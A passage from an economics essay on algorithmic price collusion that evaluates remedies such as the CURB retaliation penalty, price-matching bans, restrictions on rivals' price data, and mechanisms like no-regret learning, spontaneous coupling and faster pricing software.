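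The repair can fail badly when the developer lacks some of the cost data. In the table of four cost combinations, the correlation between competitive prices was 0.64. If the developer knows only seller 1's cost and removes its effect, the correlation between the remainders rises to 0.98. The remainders mostly reflect seller 2's cost, which moves both prices in the same direction.

Knowing both costs may not be enough either. If the regression assumes that prices rise in a straight line with each cost, the remainders in the four cases are only about 0.016, but they are identical for both sellers, so their correlation is 1. Random variation in real prices would lower this correlation, and the developer could ignore very small remainders. Even so, a regression that predicts prices well can leave highly correlated remainders when there is no collusion.

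Even petrol stations, the standard example of a common cost, do not all pay the same wholesale price. Abrantes-Metz and colleagues found that some stations in their study paid an internal transfer price that outsiders could not observe, while others paid prices that varied between zones the oil companies did not disclose. The public statewide averages were too coarse to correct for these differences. The developer would also need to know what each seller had known about demand, because two hotels with the same forecast would otherwise still look coordinated. Harrington expects considerable doubt to remain even after economists control for costs and demand.

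With enough data, the repair could detect a cartel that keeps its prices steady. Suppose the developer knows how competitive prices respond to costs, and two sellers stay at 1.925 while their common cost moves between 1 and 1.4. Each seller's remainder, the gap between its actual price and the competitive price, then rises and falls with the other's, so the two have a correlation of 1. But a developer who could predict competitive prices that well would already have the benchmark and could penalise prices above it directly.

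## Penalising responses to a rival's price cut

A price cut is unprofitable because the rival responds to it, so a developer could penalise the response instead of the price. Of the candidate penalties, this one comes closest to what Harrington means by collusion, because it acts on the reward-punishment scheme rather than on the prices the scheme produces. It doesn't use the competitive benchmark, and a developer can test how its own agent responds.

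Sivachandran and Paleja designed a penalty of this kind, called CURB ("Collusion Unwinding via Reward shaping and Belief injection"). In simulation it works better than any other penalty covered so far.

### How CURB works

CURB first classifies the rival's past prices as cooperation or defection, using a rule called the defection criterion. If the developer knows the collusive price, any other price can count as a defection. Another version counts a price as a defection if it could never earn the rival more than its Nash profit. That version is of little use in the logit duopoly because it would flag only prices below about 1.25, far under the Nash price of 1.473. In their experiments, Sivachandran and Paleja used a simpler rule that requires knowing neither the collusive price nor the Nash profit. It counts a rival's price as a defection if it is below the median for the last 500 periods.

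The next step compares the prices the agent charged just after a defection with those it charged just after cooperation. The measure is the total variation distance, which adds up the differences between the two sets of probabilities and halves the sum:

TV = ½ × Σ | P(price after defection) − P(price after cooperation) |.

Suppose an agent charges 1.8 in 80% of periods after cooperation and 1.5 in the other 20%. After a defection, it charges 1.8 in 30% and 1.5 in 70%. The distance is ½ × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. An agent that ignores its rival has a distance of 0, and one that never charges the same price in the two situations has a distance of 1.

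The agent then learns from its profit minus λ × TV. Sivachandran and Paleja divide all profits by what one seller earns at the monopoly price, so with λ = 0.2, a fully responsive agent loses a fifth of that amount in every period. The penalty applies only if the agent's average price is lower after a defection than after cooperation. With more than two sellers, the penalty uses the largest TV distance for any one rival.

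Measuring the distance from recorded prices has two drawbacks. First, an agent that picks at random among 15 prices will typically show a distance of about 0.13 over 500 periods, before the filter, by chance, although it responds to nothing. Second, the record may contain no defections. If both sellers charge 1.925 for 500 periods, no price is below the median and there is nothing to compare. The agents in the experiments made fewer random choices as training went on. After two million periods, each made a random choice about once in 3,000 periods, so most 500-period windows contained none. A developer could avoid both problems by reading the agent's policy directly, which is also what the theory behind CURB assumes.

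### The penalty threshold

In 1988 the economist Dilip Abreu analysed simple penal codes, a kind of reward-punishment scheme. The sellers follow an agreed path of prices, and if one departs from it, they switch to a path that punishes that seller. The scheme must be an equilibrium after every possible history, so that carrying out the punishment is in the punisher's interest.

A punishment that costs the undercutter something has to involve a change in the punisher's prices. Sivachandran and Paleja use this to prove a minimum distance for any scheme that sustains prices other than the Nash prices:

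ε* = (1 − δ) × Δ / (highest profit − lowest profit),

where Δ is the discounted profit that the undercutter loses through punishment. In the two-price game with δ = 0.95, grim trigger reduces a seller's future profits from 60 to 40, and one-period profits range from 1 to 4. The minimum distance is therefore 0.05 × 20 / 3, or one third. Grim trigger's actual distance is 1.

They then derive how strong the penalty must be:

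λ* = (highest profit − lowest profit) / (ε* − 2α),

where α is the largest share of prices that the defection criterion may misclassify. With no errors, λ* in the two-price game is 3 / (1/3) = 9, more than twice the most a seller can earn in a period. If the criterion misclassifies a sixth of the prices or more, the denominator is no longer positive and the guarantee disappears.

Sivachandran and Paleja start by supposing that learning has settled on a policy that punishes. They compare it with a second policy that behaves in every situation as the first does after cooperation, and so never incurs the penalty. Switching to the second policy lowers profit in each period by at most the difference between the highest and lowest profit, and when λ is above λ*, the avoided penalty is larger than that. The punishing policy therefore wasn't the best one available, so they conclude that learning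 could not have settled on it.

That last step is doubtful, because Q-learning compares individual prices, not whole policies. Suppose two grim-trigger sellers face a penalty of 10 per period, which is above the threshold. While both are pricing high, an agent's table gives 60 for staying high and 42 for undercutting. The penalty depends on the agent's policy, not on the price it charges today, so it lowers both entries by 10 / (1 − 0.95) = 200, to −140 and −158. The agent still prefers to stay high. Once a price war has started, the entries are 40 for the low price and 39 for the high one, and the low price stays ahead after 200 is subtracted from each. The agent would earn far more if it gave up its threat, but it cannot learn this from the table. Sivachandran and Paleja note in their proof that the penalty leaves the ranking of prices unchanged. They then rely on Q-learning finding the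 best policy against a fixed opponent, but that result requires the reward to depend only on the state and the action, and this reward also depends on the policy.

The theorem also covers only policies that form a simple penal code, and trained agents' policies seldom do. Sivachandran and Paleja assume that they do, based on the price wars that Calvano and colleagues observed. Lopes de Moraes and De Losso found only one pair of agents in 1,024 in which neither could gain by deviating. Frick (2026), in *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing*, trained a more modern kind of learning agent that can charge any price, not just those on a grid. Learned punishments made a one-period price cut unprofitable in 36% of the simulations. In the others, a cut would have been profitable, but typically by only hundredths of a percent.

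The penalty can still be useful, because it applies to any agent that cuts its price after its rival does, whether or not the response is part of an equilibrium. But the case for CURB has to rest on the simulations. These never used a λ above 0.5, whereas the theorem would require a λ of about 3 in the same units for grim trigger in the logit duopoly.

### What happened in the simulations

The main test used two Q-learning agents in the logit duopoly, with 20 runs of three million periods for each setting. Sivachandran and Paleja compared CURB with two rules for deciding which sellers an online platform shows to buyers. One rule favours the seller with the lower current price, and the other also takes past prices into account.

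| Agents trained with | Seller 1's price | Seller 2's price | Profit-based collusion index |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 1.814 | 1.824 | 0.882 |
| Platform rule using current prices | 1.446 | 1.720 | 0.071 |
| Platform rule using current and past prices | 1.516 | 1.567 | 0.043 |
| CURB, λ = 0.2 | 1.473 | 1.475 | 0.003 |
| CURB, λ = 0.5 | 1.473 | 1.475 | 0.002 |

CURB brought both sellers almost exactly to the Nash price. A λ of 0.05 made little difference, and 0.1 reduced collusion only partly.

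The comparison puts the platform rules at a disadvantage because Sivachandran and Paleja trained the agents with a rule in place but measured their prices after removing it. This is a fair test of what the agents had learned, but a real platform would keep its rule running. However, the profit-based index makes the first rule look more effective than it was. Seller 2's price of 1.720 was more than halfway from the Nash price to the monopoly price, but the index stayed low because the two sellers' profits averaged out near the competitive level.

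CURB also reduced collusion in other settings. With three sellers, λ = 0.2 reduced it partly and λ = 0.5 nearly eliminated it. In Cournot competition, where sellers choose quantities, λ = 0.5 brought the index to zero. CURB did better there than an alternative in which sellers could observe only a noisy market price. When deep Q-networks, which replace the table with a neural network, set the prices, every strength tested reduced collusion substantially.

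### Two sellers that never respond

The penalty alone only partly reduced collusion. Sivachandran and Paleja point out that it might fail because an agent that charges the monopoly price whatever its rival does has a distance of 0, so two such agents receive no penalty.

These agents are not in equilibrium, because either could switch permanently to 1.66, still incur no penalty, and earn 0.412 per period instead of 0.337. But a learning agent has to discover this, and agents can settle on high prices even when no threat of retaliation keeps them there. A test in which one agent was forced to cut its price fits this explanation. Without intervention, the rival followed the cut and both prices recovered within a few periods. With the penalty alone at λ = 0.5, the rival did not react at all. The penalty removed the retaliation but did not, on its own, bring prices down to the Nash level.

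CURB therefore has a second part, belief injection. Every 100 periods, it adds five invented experiences to each agent's learning, in which the agent undercuts while its rival keeps its price high and does not retaliate. In the two-price game, undercutting is worth 4 + 0.95 × 60 = 61 in such an experience, slightly more than the 60 from staying high. Its true value against a grim-trigger rival is 42.

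Belief injection alone had almost no effect, and prices reached the Nash level only when it was combined with the penalty. A plausible reason is that, as long as rivals retaliate, real punishments keep correcting what the agents learn from the invented experiences. Once the penalty has stopped the retaliation, the invented experiences match what actually happens.

The agent also learns from the invented experiences what undercutting would earn, without having to try it, because their profits are calculated from the demand formula. A developer in a real market would have to estimate these profits from the seller's own cost and sales, but would not need the rival's cost. This is an advantage over Garra's penalty, which requires the Nash and monopoly prices as inputs. Sivachandran and Paleja offer no formal guarantee for this part of the method.

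### When only one seller has the penalty

In all the experiments with CURB, including those in the appendices, every seller had the penalty. A developer can change only its own agent, so the more relevant case is a market where seller 1 has the penalty and seller 2 simply maximises profit.

The logit duopoly gives some idea of what happens if the penalty is strong enough that seller 1 never responds to its rival. Seller 2 no longer has to fear retaliation, so if seller 1 charges 1.925, seller 2 undercuts to 1.66. Joint monopoly pricing therefore breaks down even though only one seller has the penalty.

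Prices may still stay above the Nash level. Seller 1 can choose its fixed price knowing that if it charges more, seller 2 will find it profitable to charge more too. Seller 1 then does best at about 1.64, and seller 2's best reply is about 1.54. Seller 1 earns 0.237 and seller 2 earns 0.294, compared with 0.223 each at the Nash prices. Buyers pay 11% more than the competitive price at seller 1 and 5% more at seller 2, and seller 1 incurs no penalty because its price never changes. An agent would need some foresight to find this outcome, but Q-learning agents also rely on foresight to collude.

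Belief injection is riskier for a seller that adopts it alone. If seller 2 retaliates, seller 1's agent keeps receiving false evidence that seller 2 won't. The resulting price war would benefit buyers but reduce the profits of the developer's client.

### Competitors also follow price cuts

Competing sellers also cut their prices after a rival's cut, so a penalty meant to deter sellers from punishing rivals would apply to them too. In the logit duopoly, the most profitable reply to a rival's price of 1.925 is about 1.66. If the rival cuts its price to 1.473, the best reply is also 1.473. A seller that cares only about current profit will therefore lower its price by 11%, without trying to influence the rival.

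CURB gives this seller the largest possible penalty. The seller never charges the same price in the two situations, so its distance is 1, the same as grim trigger's. The total variation distance measures how often the agent's prices differ and ignores how far apart they are, so a cut of one step on the price grid counts as much as a drop from the monopoly price to the Nash price. The filter doesn't help, because the competitor's price moves in the same direction as a punisher's.

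Suppose the rival spends half its time at 1.925 and half at 1.473, in long stretches. A seller that responds to these changes earns 0.412 while the rival's price is high and 0.223 while it is low, an average of about 0.318. The best single price for all periods is about 1.59, which earns 0.308. Responding therefore adds only about 0.01 per period, while the penalty at λ = 0.2 is 0.067, so the seller will stop responding. Its customers then pay 1.59 instead of 1.66 while the rival is expensive, but 1.59 instead of 1.473 while the rival is cheap. The penalty has made the seller slower to meet a low price, the opposite of what a competition authority would want.

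A response interpreted as punishment can be smaller than an ordinary competitive response. In *Interpreting and Countering Collusion in Deep-Learning Pricing Algorithms*, Banerjee (2023) reports that two deep Q-network agents in the logit duopoly settled at an average price of 1.646. When Banerjee lowered one agent's price by about 0.157 and held it there for five periods, the other agent lowered its own by about 0.057. Banerjee interprets this as punishment. But a competitor that always charges its best reply to the rival's price would respond to the same cut, from 1.646 to 1.489, by lowering its price from 1.548 to 1.480, a fall of 0.068. After a larger cut of 0.236, Banerjee's agents lowered their price by 0.074, while the competitor would have lowered its price by 0.101.

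These are averages over 100 trained pairs, and some pairs may have reacted much more strongly. But the typical agent in a market with supracompetitive prices responded slightly less to a price cut than a competitor would have. The agents differed from competitors in their price level, which was about 0.1 above the best reply.

### When costs or rivals change

Sivachandran and Paleja state that CURB never penalises Nash play. This is correct for the case they consider, in which costs, demand and the number of sellers are fixed. The Nash price is then a single number, so a seller that charges it in every period never responds to anything, and its distance is therefore 0.

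Suppose both sellers' costs move together between 1 and 1.4, which moves the Nash price between 1.473 and 1.818. If the cost has a 90% chance of staying the same from one period to the next, a low price from the rival means that the cost was low in the previous period and probably still is. A seller that charges the Nash price in every period will therefore charge 1.473 in 90% of the periods that follow a low price and in only 10% of those that follow a high one. Its distance is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so it receives 80% of the maximum penalty even if it never looks at its rival's price.

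Testing the policy directly would remove this error. The developer could give the agent two invented histories that differ only in the rival's last price, with the cost held at 1, and see whether the agent sets different prices.

The test fails when the rival's cost changes. Suppose seller 1's cost stays at 1 and seller 2's falls from 1.4 to 1. Seller 1's Nash price falls from 1.597 to 1.473, but seller 1 may see no sign of the change except seller 2's lower price. It then has to respond to seller 2's price cut to keep charging the Nash price. The penalty would discourage seller 1 from lowering its price when its rival becomes more efficient.

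A new competitor has a similar effect. When a third identical seller enters, the Nash price falls from 1.473 to 1.370, and the two existing sellers should both cut their prices. While the 500-period record contains both old and new prices, each existing seller will appear to be retaliating against the other.

### How strong a response is too strong

Harrington anticipated part of this difficulty. He observes that collusion in the two-price game would be impossible if the law prohibited pricing algorithms that base their price on a rival's past prices. This rule is right only for that simple market, and he adds in a footnote that he does not recommend it in practice.

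Harrington nevertheless expects that a narrower, well-chosen prohibition would catch many collusive algorithms and few competitive ones. Pricing software makes a seller more efficient by estimating demand, finding the best price for current conditions, adjusting quickly when they change and tailoring prices to individual customers. None of these uses requires the software to influence what rivals charge later. Rivals' past prices may help it estimate demand, but it can then choose its own price without considering how rivals will react. Some of these uses make collusion harder, since rivals can't easily monitor a price that differs from customer to customer.

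His argument addresses an objection about efficiency but doesn't remove the false positives above. When a competing firm responds to a low price, it isn't trying to influence its rival, but its response looks the same in the data as one that is meant to. To tell them apart, a developer would have to know why the agent responds. That may be possible for software that estimates demand and then calculates a price, because an investigator can see whether the calculation includes rivals' future reactions. Harrington concedes that inspecting a deep neural network's code would reveal little.

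Harrington suggests a possible dividing line based on the size of the response. In standard models of competition, a seller only partly follows a rival's price change. If the rival raises its price by 10%, for example, the seller might raise its own by 5%. Harrington knows of no theory in which competition leads a seller to match its rival exactly, but price matching is common in known cases of collusion. He offers a ban on price-matching algorithms as a candidate for further research.

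The logit duopoly supports the first part of this. When a rival's price falls from 1.925 to 1.473, the best reply falls by about 42% as much. The trouble is that partial responses can also sustain high prices. Suppose both sellers aim for a price P and follow a share k of any departure from it by their rival, one period later. A seller that cuts its price slightly gains customers now but faces a lower rival price in the next period. The gain and the loss cancel at the price that satisfies

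P = c + μ / (1 − q − δkq),

where q is each seller's share of buyers when both charge P. With k = 0, this is the condition for the Nash price. If δk were 1, it would be the condition that Garra gives for the monopoly price. With δ = 0.95, the prices in between are:

| Share of the rival's price change that each seller follows | Price at which neither seller gains by changing its own | Price-based collusion index |
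|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.473 | 0 |
| 42%, as in an ordinary competitive reply | 1.66 | 0.41 |
| 90% | 1.87 | 0.88 |
| 100%, price matching | 1.91 | 0.96 |

Banning exact matching would achieve little here, because software that followed 90% of each change would be legal and almost as profitable. Limiting sellers to following at most 42% of a price change would help more, because this kind of scheme could then hold the price at 1.66 but not at 1.91. To push prices lower still, the developer would have to forbid responses no stronger than a competitive seller's. Two sellers at 1.66 that follow 42% of each other's price changes differ from competitive sellers only in the price they return to, so the developer would need the benchmark after all.

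### Keeping rivals' prices out of the software

Lawmakers could bar pricing software from using rivals' prices at all, which would remove the need to judge how it responds to them. The software could still use costs, stock levels, the season and other information about demand. The ban would also address a problem that exists without collusion. If one seller's software can automatically undercut a slower rival, the rival has little to gain from a price cut, and both sellers can end up charging more than the competitive price.

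The rule has drawbacks, though. Sellers that don't know their rivals' costs use posted prices to judge how much they can charge, and some would set prices too high without that information. A regulator would need access to the code to enforce the rule. The rule would also be incomplete, because an agent with a model of demand can work out its rival's price from its own sales.

A weaker version bars only the use of confidential data. The Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act, a bill US Senator Amy Klobuchar introduced in January 2024, would have outlawed pricing algorithms that use or were trained on competitors' nonpublic data. *Artificial Intelligence and Algorithmic Price Collusion in Two-sided Markets* (2024) objects that learning agents can sustain high levels of collusion with public data alone.

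The best evidence for limiting access to rivals' prices comes from an experiment on timing. In most simulations, all agents change their prices simultaneously. Conjeaud and colleagues let two Q-learning agents in the logit duopoly update at random times, and varied the probability that both would update together. They also varied what each agent knew about its rival: nothing, the rival's average price since the agent's own last update, or the rival's current price.

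Agents given no information reached high prices only if they often updated together. Agents given the average price also needed frequent joint updates. When these agents updated separately, their profits were barely above those of agents pricing at random, and almost none appeared to punish price cuts. Agents given the current price continued to collude even when they never updated together, and price cuts still set off price wars.

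This suggests that a developer or platform might not need to hide rivals' prices completely. Conjeaud and colleagues propose that platforms give pricing software averages over time instead of current prices, and that they add random delays to price updates. An agent that sees only averages could still follow a lasting fall in its rival's price, which is most of what it needs to compete. The evidence is only suggestive, because the findings for agents that saw an average or current price rest on ten runs per setting, and all the agents used Q-learning in a single market.

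Another proposal is to make all sellers change their prices at the same time, perhaps once a day, so that no seller can exploit a faster program, but in these simulations simultaneous updates made collusion easier. Western Australia has required petrol stations to set their prices simultaneously once a day since 2001, and according to Conjeaud and colleagues, most academic studies find higher prices and signs of tacit collusion there. Germany publishes petrol prices in real time without requiring simultaneous changes, and they report that publication made the market more competitive. The two markets differ in other ways, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of timing.

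Hiding current prices from sellers while showing them to buyers would be difficult, because sellers' software can read the same websites as customers. Conjeaud and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest regulating the automated collection of prices.

### Protecting the seller that cuts its price

Retaliation deters a price cut only because it takes profit away from the seller that made the cut. Banerjee tested a way to protect that profit without penalising anyone's response. An operator, such as a platform or buyers' group, collects commitments from buyers to purchase below the recent market price. It then offers these buyers as a block to any seller whose price is low enough, and the lowest qualifying price wins. The winner keeps those customers for a fixed time, even if its rival starts a price war, while other buyers continue to use the ordinary market.

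Banerjee trained 100 pairs of agents with this arrangement and 100 without it. Both groups chose from the same prices and received the same information, which did not include the existence of the arrangement. The arrangement lowered average prices from 11.75% above the Nash price to 6.23% above it. This removed 47% of the excess when the two sellers had equal costs, and about 36% when their costs differed. In a separate test, Banerjee forced one agent to make a price cut large enough to qualify, and the cut was profitable only with the arrangement.

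The effect is smaller than CURB's, but the arrangement avoids CURB's false positives, because sellers can respond to each other however they like and nobody has to decide whether a response is a punishment. The arrangement requires buyers willing to commit in advance, as they might for petrol or generic medicines, and an operator to organise them. A developer who controls one pricing agent can't provide either.

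## High prices that arise without retaliation

Prices could stay high even if a developer had a perfect penalty on retaliation, one that applied to every punishment and to no competitive price cuts. A seller can commit to a pricing rule that makes it profitable for its rival to charge more, two agents can make the same learning mistake together, and a seller with faster software can give a slower rival little reason to compete.

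### A learner against random prices

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) studies two sellers of an identical product that costs nothing to make. In each round the cheaper seller makes the sale, and if they charge the same price they split it. The monopoly price is 1, the most the buyer will pay, while competition pushes the price close to zero.

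The first seller uses a no-regret learner. Over a long run, such an algorithm earns on average at least as much as the best single price would have earned against the prices its rival charged. The second seller draws its price at random from the same distribution in every round, regardless of what happened before.

Suppose there are 20 possible prices, 0.05, 0.10 and so on up to 1, and the second seller picks each equally often. The learner's average profit depends on its own price as follows:

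| Learner's price | Share of sales | Average profit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 92.5% | 0.093 |
| 0.30 | 72.5% | 0.218 |
| 0.50 | 52.5% | 0.263 |
| 0.70 | 32.5% | 0.228 |
| 0.90 | 12.5% | 0.113 |

A learner that kept charging 0.10 would earn much less than it would have earned at 0.50, so a no-regret algorithm has to move up to 0.50. The second seller then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and earns 0.125 per round. The buyer pays 0.39 on average. In this market, no one-shot Nash equilibrium has a price above 0.10, and two sellers charging 0.10 would earn only 0.05 each.

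The second seller's randomness is essential. If that seller always charged 0.45, the learner would settle on 0.40 and take every sale. With random prices, the learner can't predict the next one, so it has to choose between selling often at a low price and less often at a high one.

The second seller can earn much more than it would by picking every price equally often. With continuous prices, its best distribution charges more than p with probability 0.37/p, for every p between 0.37 and 1. The learner then earns 0.37 at any price in that range, so a tiny adjustment to the distribution makes the learner prefer a price just under 1. Each seller earns 1/e, or about 0.37, and the buyer pays about 0.74 on average. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues computed the best distribution for markets with up to 200 prices and found nearly the same profits.

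The theorem extends beyond the example to any no-regret learner and any rival that earns at least as much as it would by picking every price equally often. Both sellers then earn a fraction of monopoly revenue that doesn't shrink as the price grid becomes finer and the competitive price approaches zero. The learner shares in the gain because a rival that earns c per round on average must charge at least c/2 in at least a fraction c/2 of rounds. The learner could therefore have earned at least c²/8 per round by always charging c/2, and a no-regret algorithm must do about as well.

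The theorem assumes two identical sellers, at least 20 evenly spaced prices, and total demand that doesn't fall as prices rise towards 1. Each seller also observes the distribution its rival draws from, not just the price drawn. The proof guarantees the random seller just under 1% of monopoly revenue and the learner about a thousandth of a percent, so the evidence for near-monopoly prices comes from the computed cases.

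Arunachaleswaran and colleagues extend the theorem to a logit market in which every buyer buys from one of the two sellers. In the standard logit duopoly, where buyers can also buy from neither, commitment seems to raise prices less. A seller's best fixed price to commit to is about 1.64, closer to the Nash price than to the monopoly price.

Prices fall to the competitive level if both sellers use mean-based learners, which rarely choose a price that has done clearly worse on average than another price against the rival's past prices. Many standard no-regret algorithms are mean-based. The highest price in use always earns less than some lower price, so both learners abandon it. The next-highest price then also earns less than some lower price, and so on down the grid. This could take an extremely long time, because the proof's bound on the number of rounds includes the factor k^(3k) for k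 prices, which is about 10^78 when k is 20. The result doesn't extend to every no-regret learner, since some pairs can sustain high prices.

A mean-based learner produces competitive prices against another mean-based learner, but high prices against a rival that picks prices at random. A penalty on retaliation would apply to neither seller in the second case, because the random seller never responds to anything and the learner, once it has settled, charges about the same price whatever its rival charged last.

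### Two agents making the same mistake

The random seller in that example follows a strategy its developer chose deliberately. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (Banchio and Mantegazza, 2022) explains how prices can rise when neither agent has such a plan. Its agents use a simple form of Q-learning with no memory of past prices, so each agent keeps only one profit estimate per price.

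Suppose that in Harrington's two-price game, both sellers care only about current profit and give each new result a weight of 0.1. Both have been pricing high, and each estimates a profit of 3 from the high price and 2.9 from the low one. Seller 1 then happens to try the low price.

| Period | Prices (seller 1, seller 2) | Profits | Seller 1's new estimates (high, low) | Seller 2's new estimates (high, low) |
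|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Low, high | 4, 1 | 3.00, 3.01 | 2.80, 2.90 |
| 2 | Low, low | 2, 2 | 3.00, 2.91 | 2.80, 2.81 |
| 3 | High, low | 1, 4 | 2.80, 2.91 | 2.80, 2.93 |
| 4 | Low, low | 2, 2 | 2.80, 2.82 | 2.80, 2.84 |
| 5 | Low, low | 2, 2 | 2.80, 2.74 | 2.80, 2.75 |
| 6 | High, high | 3, 3 | 2.82, 2.74 | 2.82, 2.75 |

Seller 1 earns more from its experiment, so it keeps the low price. Seller 2 loses its customers, lowers its estimate for the high price and switches too. Now both earn only 2, and their estimates for the low price drop. Their estimates for the high price hardly change because they aren't using it, so those estimates still mostly reflect the time when both sellers priced high. The high price soon looks better to both of them. If each seller tries the low price at random about once in 200 periods, prices usually won't fall again for a few hundred periods.

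Banchio and Mantegazza call this spontaneous coupling. The agents experiment independently, but their estimates become linked because each agent's profit depends on both prices. Each agent learns what the high and low prices earn when its rival charges the same price. It rarely learns how much it would gain by staying low while its rival stayed high, which is the information it most needs.

The price record shows a price cut, a short price war and a return to the original prices, the pattern that Calvano and colleagues interpreted as punishment. But these agents can't remember a rival's price, so they can't punish a price cut. A penalty based on recorded prices might count the pattern as retaliation, while a penalty based directly on an agent's policy would have only a single, unconditional price to evaluate.

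Coupling may be temporary. Banchio and Mantegazza approximate learning as a continuous process, whereas *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (2024) cites work by Xu and Zhao that keeps the updates random and discrete. In that work, the price cycle eventually disappears and the agents reach the Nash equilibrium. This is reassuring only if it happens soon enough to matter to customers.

### Learning from prices the agent didn't charge

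Banchio and Mantegazza prove that coupling disappears when an agent updates its estimates for all prices at the same speed. Asker, Fershtman and Pakes had already found the same remedy by simulation in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing* (2022). Their two sellers offer identical products that cost 2 to make, and buyers will pay up to 10. There are two Nash equilibria, with prices of 2.03 and 2.13. The agents have no memory and maximize only current profit, so they have neither the means nor the incentive to punish a rival.

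An agent that updates only its profit estimate for the price it just charged can get stuck on one price. All its estimates start too high, and each price it tries earns less than estimated, often because its rival is cheaper and it sells nothing. Eventually both agents happen to choose the same price, say 8.34, and earn 3.17 each. If all their other estimates are below 3.17 by then, neither agent will ever change its price. Either could earn roughly 6.2 by charging about 0.10 less, but its estimate for that lower price was last updated when its rival was undercutting it.

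The alternative is to update the estimated value of every price in every period, using the profit the agent would have earned against its rival's actual price. *The Impact of AI Design on Pricing* (Asker, Fershtman and Pakes, 2023) repeats the comparison with agents that remember the last pair of prices and value future profit, with a discount factor of 0.95.

| Estimates the agent updates | Median price, current profit only | Range over 100 runs | Median price, with memory and future profit |
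|---|---|---|---|
| Only the price it charged | 8.34 | 5.06 to 10.00 | 10.00 |
| Every price, knowing the demand curve | 2.13 | 2.13 in every run | 6.25 |
| Any price whose estimate conflicts with downward-sloping demand | 2.13 | 2.03 to 3.84 | 7.50 |

The version in the last row needs very little information. An agent that sold nothing at a price of 5 would also have sold nothing at 6, so it can lower its estimate for 6 without trying it. The agent doesn't have to know the competitive price or its rival's cost.

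Asker and colleagues prove that when agents pursue only current profit, prices under the full remedy can settle only at a Nash equilibrium. If an agent could earn more at some other price, its estimate for that price would keep rising until the agent switched to it. Evidence from other markets is mixed. In the first-price auctions of *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022), the same change brought revenue close to the Nash level. *Memoryless Algorithmic Collusion* (2024) describes a second-price auction with three unequal bidders in which the change made bidding less competitive.

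More experimentation did little to lower prices. The median price was 4.15 even when agents still chose at random in about 40% of periods just before they stopped experimenting. Adding competitors helped a good deal. With four sellers that updated only the price they charged, about 20% of runs ended above the Nash level, compared with all runs with two sellers.

The last column of the table shows that the remedy stops working once agents value the future. An agent can calculate what a price cut would earn today, but it has to estimate what the cut would earn later, and a low estimate deters it just as a threat would. Asker and colleagues point out that much of the price increase has nothing to do with punishment. Agents that had no memory, placed no value on future profits, and updated only the price they charged already reached a price of 8.34.

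This also helps explain why CURB needed invented experiences of undercutting, which supply the information these agents lack. But a developer who corrects this mistake may expose the agent to the first mechanism, because an agent that updates every price and pursues current profit behaves much like the learner above. A rival that commits to high random prices can draw its prices up.

### One seller with faster software

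In *Competition in Pricing Algorithms*, Brown and MacKay (2019) collected hourly prices for allergy medicines from the five largest online retailers in that category. Two retailers could change a price within an hour, one changed its prices daily, and two changed theirs once a week. For the same products, the daily retailer charged about 10% more than the fastest one, and the weekly retailers charged about 30% more.

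The proposed explanation is that a price cut wins the slow seller few customers, because its rival can respond before the slow seller changes its price again. The slow seller therefore keeps its price high, and the fast seller charges somewhat less and takes a larger share of sales. In the logit duopoly, the outcome is the same as when one seller commits to a fixed price, and both sellers earn more than they would at the Nash price.

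Both sellers gain from the difference in speed, so neither has a reason to remove it. When Brown and MacKay let firms choose how often to update, the firms chose different frequencies. Brown and MacKay also show that when every seller has fast software, simple rules that set a price as a linear function of the rival's price can support prices as high as fully collusive ones, without any separate punishment phase. Such rules are common in practice and sometimes go wrong. Two sellers on Amazon once raised the price of a book about flies to nearly $24 million, because one set its price at 1.270589 times its rival's and the other at 0.9983 times. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27%.

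Brown and MacKay fitted their model to the retail data and estimated that differences in pricing technology raised average prices by 5% and reduced consumer surplus by 4%. These figures depend on the model, since nobody observed the same retailers with equal technology. The price differences between retailers might also partly reflect other things, such as customer loyalty.

The more recent *Algorithmic Coercion with Faster Pricing* (Brown and MacKay, 2025) shows that a fast seller that also commits to a pricing rule for many periods can raise prices by itself, even against a rival that cares only about current profit and so couldn't take part in collusion. The fast seller can earn more than it would under full collusion, and customers can end up worse off. In simulations, a rival that learned its prices from experience quickly reached the same outcome. This case is closer to retaliation,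 because the fast seller's rule is designed to make high prices the rival's best choice.

In the simpler case, a penalty that correctly targeted retaliation would apply to neither seller, because the slow seller sets a price and leaves it there, and the fast seller makes the ordinary competitive reply. A cruder penalty on all responses would apply to the fast seller, but only by penalizing it for undercutting its rival. Price records are also of little help in detecting the problem. MacKay and Brown told the UK competition authority that prices in an affected market may vary substantially between firms, so investigators can't look only for stable and equal prices.

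### Punishment and error in the same experiment

These mechanisms can be hard to separate from punishment even when researchers control the whole market. Frick trained 100 pairs of agents in the logit duopoly for 50,000 periods, far fewer than Q-learning needs. The agents used soft actor-critic, a method in which one neural network sets the price and another estimates how profitable it will be. On average, they earned about 30% of the extra profit available from collusion, less than the 40% Frick gives for sellers that price at random.

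Frick then forced each agent in turn to make the one-period price cut that would earn the most if its rival didn't react. Of these cuts, 36% lost money, and the others typically gained only hundredths of a percent. When the agent repeated the unprofitable cuts for five periods, 83% still lost money.

Neither number is strong evidence that nearly all the pairs were close to an equilibrium supported by punishment. Two sellers that earn 30% of the extra profit each charge about 1.56. If one of them made the best one-period price cut and its rival did not respond, it would gain 0.9% of one period's profit. Frick's training results average the gain over 100 periods, which turns 0.9% into 0.009%. The median gain Frick reports is about 0.003%, and a quarter of the gains are above 0.017%. We would therefore expect gains this small even without punishment, because prices were not far above the Nash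 level.

The share of unprofitable cuts has a similar problem. It was 41% after 10,000 periods, when prices were still near the Nash level and there was little to punish. The price paths are better evidence. In the pairs that passed the test, the rival matched the cut and prices then climbed back gradually.

Frick concludes that about half the runs show learned punishment, while the rest show prices that are either unconditionally high or chaotic. A different algorithm, proximal policy optimisation, earned over 80% of the extra profit within about 5,000 periods by charging high prices whatever its rival did. A penalty on retaliation would not affect this method, which was the faster and more profitable of the two.

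### Collusion, error or market power

Calvano and colleagues distinguish collusion in Harrington's sense from high prices that result from a failure to optimise, in which at least one seller overlooks a more profitable strategy. If these are the only two possibilities, a developer should penalise retaliation and rely on better software to fix the other high prices, since a firm that is losing money through poor learning has a reason to improve its software. *Artificial Collusion* similarly suggests that a firm might not choose a learning algorithm that its rivals can exploit.

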